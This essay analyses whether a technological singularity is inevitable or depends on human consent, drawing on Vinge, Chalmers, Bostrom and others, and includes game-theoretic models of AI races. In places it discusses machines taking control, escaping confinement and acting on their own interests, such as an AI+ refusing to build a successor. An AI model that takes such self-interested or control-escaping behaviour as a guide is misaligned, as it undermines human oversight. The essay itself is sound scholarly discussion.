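# Is the technological singularity driven by technical trends, or does it depend on people's willingness to give up power?

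## What the singularity is and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than humans drive change too fast for humans to direct or foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea first, and philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have since taken it up. Some forecasters think that competition will keep hardware and software improving until a singularity comes, whatever societies decide. Others reply that people have to build at least the first machines, let them run and hand them decisions, and that people might refuse.

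The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958) describes it in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as they were. Ulam does not make clear which speaker used the phrase, and his sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

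In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of such ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used today. The result would be a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build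 his machine in the twentieth century, but no one had built one by the century's end.

In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence, which he insisted was its essence. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. From the steady improvement of computer hardware, Vinge inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

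### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" to mean several different things, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted the uses into three schools.

One school uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. It holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. The best-known curve of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

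Another school uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress is rapid until it reaches physical limits.

The remaining sense of "singularity" is a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky considers this the original sense and credits it to Vinge. Anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody with only human intelligence can predict what a superhuman intelligence would do with the world. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors had already run into this limit as "an opaque wall across the future".

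These ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who extrapolates Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is predicting a period that is unpredictable under Vinge's definition. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after human engineers stop setting it, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny. Trend lines are therefore evidence about progress up to superhuman machines, but very poor evidence about anything after that.

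Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that all careful accounts of the singularity include acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history. A person can accept some of these and reject others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale one more leap in complexity matters no more than the earlier ones did.

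The two sides of the present dispute use "singularity" in different senses. Those who think a singularity will come regardless usually argue from accelerating change to an intelligence explosion, as Vinge does from the trend in hardware. Those who stress human choice mostly mean only the explosion. The clearest example is the philosopher David Chalmers, who in *The Singularity* (2010) reserves the word for Good's mechanism and thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to stop it. Because that mechanism consists of separate acts of design, someone can decline to continue at points along the way. The limit to prediction is a problem for both sides, because forecasters cannot extrapolate through the event and anyone who consents to a singularity does so without knowing what it will be like.

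Looser use of the term has spread recently. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change again. If a singularity can begin without a tipping point, it is hard to say what refusing one would involve, so the dispute makes more sense as one about an intelligence explosion and the loss of human direction that would follow.

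### Two claims that could be false

In this report, the inevitability claim is that, given present trends, no likely social response would change whether a singularity comes or have much effect on when. The opposing consent claim is that its arrival depends on choices people could make differently.

Both claims can be read in ways that make them true but uninteresting. People have to build the first machines, and even Vinge, who thought competition made the singularity inevitable, called humans "the initiators". A singularity also arrives if every trend leading to it continues, since those trends consist largely of people deciding to spend money on chips and research. The disagreement is over the words "likely" and "could". The inevitability claim fails if a law, treaty or refusal with a decent chance of happening would delay a singularity for decades or prevent it permanently. The consent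 claim fails if others reach the same point at about the same time whenever one firm or country stops.

Evidence that people could delay the singularity for decades is often not evidence that they could prevent it for good. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will come "before long", by which he means within centuries. A treaty that held AI back for fifty years would falsify Vinge's forecast but not Chalmers's. Prevention is also much harder than a long delay, because it has to hold every year, indefinitely. If a worldwide ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, its chance of lasting a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting two centuries would be about 13 per cent.

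Building a capable system and deploying it widely require the agreement of different people. A developer can build one privately with the consent of its staff, its investors and any government that has authority over it. Wide deployment requires customers, employers, officials and armies to adopt it. Which of these a singularity would require depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that runs on software improvements alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because it involves training new models, while chip production has the longest because it involves building new factories. A software explosion might therefore happen inside one company, with very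 few people able to block it. An explosion that needs factories also needs the cooperation of suppliers, power companies and planning authorities, any of whom might delay it.

Progress might also stall for technical reasons, in which case neither side is right about the cause. Vinge considered this possibility in light of a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which would have left the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have some very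 powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end.

An intelligence explosion could also start and then fizzle out. Good's mechanism depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, gains compound. If each generation of machines also runs twice as fast as the last, and the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, however many generations it includes, though the laws of physics would eventually stop the speedup. If returns diminish instead, progress can level off. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain makes possible a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), these gains raise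 intelligence only about 21 per cent above where it started, no matter how long the process runs. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the mechanism itself, though he finds proportionality the more plausible assumption.

If no singularity happens, the reason could be that technical progress stalled or that people successfully refused to give up power. Its absence by 2030 or 2050 would therefore not by itself support the claim that a singularity depends on people's consent. Defenders of that claim would have to show that people could have continued toward one and chose not to.

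### Two meanings of giving up power

"Willingness to give up power" can mean delegation, in which a machine makes decisions or does work that a person previously controlled. Good (1959) already expected delegation in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture. He predicted that after the explosion all the problems of science and technology would be "handed over to machines" and people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problems, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

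A singularity probably needs some delegation, because machines can design better machines only if someone lets them, but how much it needs is less clear. In a passage of his 1965 paper that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He seems to have thought that people might hand over research without giving up all control.

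Giving up power can also mean forgoing an advantage. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology because it seems too dangerous. Whoever relinquishes AI gives up the money, military strength or standing it would have brought. Stopping a singularity requires this kind of sacrifice from the people with the most to gain.

Someone who clings to power may therefore bring a singularity closer. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed adoption. They write about technology in general, and mostly about states adopting foreign inventions, so their argument applies more to deployment than to invention. But Chalmers encountered the same reasoning about AI when he discussed the intelligence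 explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. The consensus there was that the American government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power got it first. One seminar is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it illustrates the motive. People who reason this way would build superhuman AI to avoid losing power to other people, even if they had no wish to hand power to machines.

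A society unwilling to give up power in either sense would race to build the machines and then try to keep humans in charge of them, which is a very different policy from refusing to build them.

### Determinism and momentum

Historians have long had much the same argument about technology in general. Technological determinism combines two separate ideas, that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The famous examples mostly concern the second idea. Smith (1994) opens the modern debate in *Does Technology Drive History?* with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist, which is about how machines affect a social order. The inevitability claim concerns the first idea, that society has little say in which machines are developed.

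Strong determinism holds that politics can decide nothing about the outcome except perhaps its date. Weak determinism holds that technology makes some options cheaper or more tempting than others, and that rivals punish anyone who rejects them, but that people can still reject them if they accept the losses. A weak determinist could accept either the inevitability claim or the consent claim about AI, depending on how large those losses turn out to be.

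Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, took a middle view. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) treats technologies as sociotechnical systems and argues that anyone who wants to manage technological change has to master social, political and economic factors as well as technical ones. His main example was electric power. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he explained the course of electrification by social demands and constraints as well as by what the science made possible. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, recounts one of his examples, in which apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. Hughes concluded from such episodes that technology is quite tamable. They are good evidence that people can delay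 a technology, but no evidence that they can prevent it, since England did electrify. The councils also held up only deployment, while engineers elsewhere went on improving the technology.

In Hughes's notion of technological momentum, people can decide fairly freely what to use a young technology for and how far to let it spread. As it matures, factories, careers, investments and habits come to depend on it, and changing course becomes harder. It then looks as if it were developing by its own logic, although people put every part of it in place. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, argues that technology is not fate, but that people are not free to make whatever they please, and that some of the forces steering development come from technology itself.

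If AI behaves like Hughes's systems, the consent claim may have been stronger in 1965 than it is now. Refusing was easy when a handful of laboratories did the work, and it is much harder once whole industries have invested in the result. However, even Hughes's mature systems can be steered with difficulty, and his concept does not measure how much difficulty.

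## The argument that competition makes it unstoppable

The best-known argument that nobody can stop a singularity comes from a few lines of Vinge's 1993 essay. After listing technical reasons why a singularity might never happen, he wrote that if it can happen, it will. He thought progress toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it.

Vinge argues that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids the advance goes without this advantage while other countries do not, so the ban only ensures that someone else gets the technology first. He leaves readers to infer that governments that see this will not impose a ban, and that any that do so anyway will lose influence to those that did not.

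Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety. He thought that any rules built into a superhuman machine that were strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the more dangerous models. He also thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence by improving computer networks and the interfaces between people and machines, which would probably be much easier than pure AI. Most developers of these technologies do not see their work as a step toward superhuman intelligence. A government can hardly forbid every improvement to an interface, even though it can identify and close AI laboratories.

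Vinge conceded only that humans are the initiators. He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche. They have some freedom to set the initial conditions so that events unfold in a less hostile way, although it may not be clear which push is the right one. On this view, people have some influence over how a singularity happens but cannot decide whether it does.

The argument works only if some country or company stays outside any ban. That is a political premise, and Vinge's only support for it is "humans' natural competitiveness". Each advance must also be worth having for whoever adopts it, which is easier to believe of a better chip than of a machine that might kill its owner.

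### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, also expected machines to overtake people, but he concluded that people should stop developing them. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he discussed robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge programs, so only large governments could make them. Joy feared that the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group could do enormous harm, especially if it made things that copy themselves.

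His answer was relinquishment. He wanted societies to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, with inspectors checking compliance as they do for some weapons. Scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and refuse work that could cause mass harm.

If a few people can build a dangerous technology in an ordinary laboratory, as Joy feared, his remedy is hard to enforce because inspectors have to watch every laboratory. The most capable AI systems have so far needed large data centers, which makes them more like nuclear weapons in this respect than Joy expected, but that may not last. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a ban enforced through data centers could delay superintelligence,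 but it would become harder to enforce every year.

Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that society was canceling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He argued that giving up whole fields would take something like a worldwide totalitarian government, and that the work would otherwise continue underground, done by the least responsible people. But he accepted narrower measures, such as limited moratoriums on particular technologies, along with heavy investment in defenses.

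In the chapter answering his critics, Kurzweil addressed the objection that government regulation would halt progress. He granted that regulation can slow particular projects, but he expected overall progress to continue as researchers found other routes to the same result. He based this expectation on his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.

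Kurzweil did not separate his claim that a ban would be wrong from his claim that it would fail, and the two are in tension. A ban could deprive cancer patients of their treatments only if it worked. His remark about totalitarian government also implies that people could stop the technology if they accepted terrible consequences. Much of his reply is therefore an argument that people should not stop the technology, which assumes that they could.

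In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis made the narrower argument that a ban would fail. He argued that countries could not verify an agreement to limit AI, because AI has both civilian and military uses and is easy to hide. He also doubted that Joy's oath would work, because governments would press scientists to break it, profits would tempt them to, and they often could not tell in advance which research would lead to harm. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid complained in 2001 that Joy had tunnel vision and left out the social factors that shape what becomes of a technology. Their complaint also applies to Vinge and Kurzweil, since all three expected the machines to arrive by default.

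### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea behind these arguments more precisely in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively stop.

The conjecture has no date, so a delay of a thousand years would not refute it. Bostrom also pointed out that it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might continue research in general but never develop some technology that they could have.

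People who favor relinquishment, such as Joy, hope to stop some parts of science while the rest continues. Bostrom's conjecture requires only that research as a whole continue, so a world that banned superintelligence forever and kept working on everything else would meet that condition and falsify the conjecture. Bostrom thinks this unlikely because a great many people have a very long time to try. A permanent ban has to hold against all of them. This is a reason to doubt that a technology can be prevented forever, but it has almost no bearing on whether people could delay one for fifty years.

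### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a mathematical counterpart to Vinge's remark about rules and competition. It models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

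The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

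Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

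*s* = μ/(*en*),

or total safety if μ is at least as large as *en*.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile (*e* = ½), they choose total safety and there is no risk of disaster. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

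Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. If the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then probably a strong one with little reason to take risks.

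This model shows how much safety racers sacrifice, but not whether they would stop, because no team can stay out and somebody always builds the AI. In the example with two hostile teams, each team wins half the time and its AI works in half of those cases, so each team's expected payoff is only ¼. If both teams valued a world without the AI at more than that, both would want to call off the race, which the model doesn't allow. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. Their results support what Vinge wrote about safety rules but do not settle his claim about bans.

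### A game in which the powers can refrain

A simple game, with payoffs invented for illustration, can include the missing option. Two powers each decide once whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, each gets 6, and if both build, each gets 4. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster, in which case both get −20 instead. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. The table gives one power's expected payoff in each case.

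| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 6 | −20*p* |
| **Build** | 10 − 30*p* | 4 − 24*p* |

If the rival builds, building is better than refraining by 4 − 4*p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. The power faces the danger either way, so it may as well compete for the prize. If the rival refrains, building is better only when 10 − 30*p* is more than 6, that is, when *p* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

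Below 2/15, each power does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge is right in this case. Above 2/15, each power does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both build and one in which both refrain.

When *p* is 20 per cent, refraining is the better choice for a power that thinks its rival is at least 62 per cent likely to refrain. That threshold rises to 87 per cent when *p* is 15 per cent and falls to 36 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing can give them this confidence. Penalties change the payoffs instead, and one that took more than 4 points from a lone builder would make mutual restraint stable even if the technology were perfectly safe.

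Some officials may think domination by a rival is much worse than a payoff of 0. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind, much as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communism. Suppose being left behind is worth −10 in the game. The threshold of 2/15 does not change, because it depends only on what a power does when its rival refrains. But at *p* = 20 per cent, the power now has to be 85 per cent sure that its rival will refrain, instead of 62 per cent. Mutual restraint is still possible, but fear of domination makes it much harder to reach.

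Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so each power acts on its own estimate. Suppose one power puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 30. The optimist expects 8.5 from building alone, which beats 6, so it builds whatever the other does. The pessimist sees this and builds too, although by its own estimate it now expects −3.2, compared with 6 if both had held back. One confident power is enough to start the race, and the more powers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is confident. Rendall and colleagues describe this as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

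A country may also believe that the risk depends on who builds the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States compete hard to stay ahead, partly because it could then use some of its lead to make AI safe. If someone thinks *p* is low for their own country and high for its rival, their reason to race grows stronger as the rival's AI looks more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed an American government would care about safety once it was ahead, and that China would let it get ahead.

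Vinge's argument therefore depends on what rivals believe about the risk and about each other. The game gives the least support to his claim that governments would continue even in deadly fear. If both governments believe that *p* is well above 2/15, their fear makes mutual restraint stable, but both will still build if each expects the other to.

Vinge has a good answer, which is that the powers face this decision with every advance in automation. Most advances offer a real advantage and almost no risk of disaster, so *p* is far below the threshold and everyone builds. Restraint becomes stable only at a step that the powers recognize as dangerous before they take it, but Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". Restraint therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can measure how dangerous the next system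 is.

The game also rests on the assumption that the second builder adds no danger, which favors racing. Suppose instead that each project has its own independent chance *p* of causing the disaster. If both build, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 2*p* − *p*², and once *p* is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent, refraining is better even when the rival builds. A power that believed this would stay out of the race, though its rival's project could still cause the disaster.

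In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use payoff tables to argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can match the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear war more likely. Then they lower racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centers that run it. They rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 would stop the most capable states.

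Racing alone is now worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, which corresponds to *p* = 2/15 in the game above. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct only if a dominant strategy must be better whatever the rival does. In their revised table, racing does just as well as refraining against a rival who refrains, and better against a rival who races, so any doubt that the rival will refrain is a reason to race. Their better argument, which the table leaves out, is that a country can influence its rival's choice. Holding back gives the rival less reason to hurry, and the country can also offer verified agreements or threaten to sabotage projects that go too far. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

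They expect threats of sabotage to work only for a time, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. A ban faces the same difficulty, which again makes delay more plausible than prevention.

### Whether there is a race at all

This argument assumes that rivals are trying to win. In a 2025 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. Almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of this story is in the West, and many of them benefit from it through their investments or lighter regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

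Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that talk of an arms race justifies aggressive investment and helps companies write the policies that govern them.

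A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, so the evidence about China matters more than the evidence about motives. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state determined to build AGI presumably would. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race they would not expect researchers to move between laboratories and countries, or developers to publish many leading models for anyone to download, yet both still happen.

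Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have declared that they are pursuing AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to it. Public documents also reveal little about secret programs, and Rendall and colleagues claim only that China does not appear to be racing in public. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Most likely, neither government had fully committed to a race for superintelligence, but many American officials and executives believed that China had.

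That belief may be enough for Vinge's argument. In the game, a power builds when its confidence in the other falls below some level, whether or not that loss of confidence is justified. Rendall and colleagues accept that the race may be largely a story, but warn that China may feel compelled to run it if the story takes hold. Transformer describes how this could happen. American officials published their AI plan, which opened with a line about a race for global dominance, during a large AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

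But a race that depends on what each side believes about the other is easier to stop than one that follows from the technology. If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, accurate information about China weakens the American case for racing, and governments can get that information through inspections and ordinary diplomacy. The natural human competitiveness Vinge describes would remain, but it would not by itself give either side reason to believe that the other was about to build superintelligence.

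If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real competitors are American companies, the US government already has authority over most of them. No company can safely stop alone, for the reasons Vinge gave, but an American law could stop them all at once, without a treaty or trust between rivals. The usual objection is that China would then overtake them, so legislators' beliefs about China affect even a mostly domestic race.

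## The argument that it needs human consent

Vinge expected rivalry to overcome any reluctance to build superhuman machines. Chalmers left room for reluctance in the argument for a singularity itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

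1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterward.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterward.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive before too long, again absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, he would be claiming only that a singularity will happen unless something stops it. Under his definition, a proof that nobody can design a machine cleverer than a human would refute a premise rather than count as a defeater.

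Chalmers needs the qualifier because his evidence is about abilities. He argues, for example, that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would be an AI. This shows at most that people will be able to make AI. To get from "able to" to "will", Chalmers assumes in a footnote that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favorable. So even if every technical claim is true, two kinds of defeater could prevent a singularity. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include a lack of will to build the machines and a decision to prevent others from building them.

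A lack of will would prevent AI+ only if everyone able to build it did not want to. Active prevention can succeed even if many people want to build it, provided that those with the power to stop them are determined to do so. Chalmers mentions legal, financial and military means, though he doubts that they would work indefinitely.

Chalmers also concedes that nothing internal to AI can rule out a war that sets technology back or a decision to halt the research. A graph of what machines can do is only indirect evidence about whether people will go on using those abilities. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but that it is far from obvious there will be any. He therefore supports only part of the consent claim. He shows that the usual argument for a singularity leaves the question of will open, but does not say that people are likely to refuse.

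Defeaters can arise at each of the three steps, including the last, where machines do the designing. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because people built it that way, or because it worked out that a successor would be bad for it. Someone who expects a singularity can reply that one AI+ that greatly values making better ones is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that AI+ comes first, but if others already exist, they might keep it under control. So people's choices matter most before the first AI+ exists, and after that mainly through the motives they gave it.

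### Chalmers's second thoughts about prevention

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article. Hardly any of them seem to have discussed the obstacle he considered most likely, which is that people might refuse. He counted seven commentators as wholehearted skeptics, but none of the skeptical arguments he answers is about refusal. The skeptics argued that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture, that the brain is too complex to copy, or that returns would diminish.

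Chalmers's reply makes prevention look harder. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would watch for attempts to build other AI+ systems and stop them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so by the time someone finishes a nanny at one level, someone else will probably have an ordinary system at the next level, which the nanny cannot control. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could ruin it. He also thinks it "probably inevitable" that someone will eventually produce an unconfined AI+.

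That prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea that motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, unless Chalmers thinks defeaters in general are fairly unlikely. A lack of will could be the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen and still be unlikely. His worry about the breakaway group also resembles Vinge's argument about bans.

### A resistive term

The economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). In one of them, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "most of humanity won't take part", because a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. By this he meant that nothing works perfectly and that power and supplies fail. He expected the few people who went ahead to need protection from an outraged majority, and that majority's cooperation if they wanted any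 physical power.

Benford was borrowing from physics, and a simple model shows when he is right. Let *x* be the capability of the machines, and suppose that it starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*². Then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. A resistance of *kx* reduces the growth rate to *x*² − *kx*. If *k* is ½, *x* still becomes infinite, but at about *t* = 1.39. If *k* is more than 1, *x* shrinks from the start and the singularity never comes. The same resistance would not prevent the singularity if it began after *x* had grown larger than *k*.

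The result changes if resistance increases faster than the growth it opposes. If the term subtracted is *cx*³ instead, *x* levels off at 1/*c*, however small *c* is. With *c* = 0.01, resistance is hardly noticeable at first, but capability never passes 100. Benford's remark is true of this kind of resistance. Resistance that grows more slowly than the technology delays a singularity if it is weak, and prevents one only if it is strong early on. No society follows equations this simple, but they show why it matters whether opposition intensifies as machines improve.

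In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list discussing the comments, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) was unconvinced. He wrote that a superintelligence might find ways around the obstacles, and that an interruption might be temporary, with the rest of humanity following once someone removed its cause. But he thought Benford had made a useful point that a few individuals might pass through a singularity on a different timescale from everybody else.

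Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but he disagreed with Benford about dependence. He thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not particularly need the people left behind. He may be right, but until machines can build and run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, people can withhold things the machines need. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long machines would depend on people.

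### A surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More developed the point about cooperation more fully in the same discussion. He was sure that people would eventually create human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, since a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for results. For his more important argument, he assumed that superintelligence does arrive suddenly. To change the world drastically, he wrote, it would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others", including people, companies and other machines, and it would have to work mostly at their pace.

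More's evidence was the history of business computing. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around the machines. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligence would spread in a similar way and speed up the whole economy as it spread. He thought the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and that one or a few would make little difference.

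More made an exception if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence, because machines could then make physical changes without waiting for people. This exception brings him close to Vinge, who replied that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. If Vinge is right about infrastructure, More has described only an early stage of the transition.

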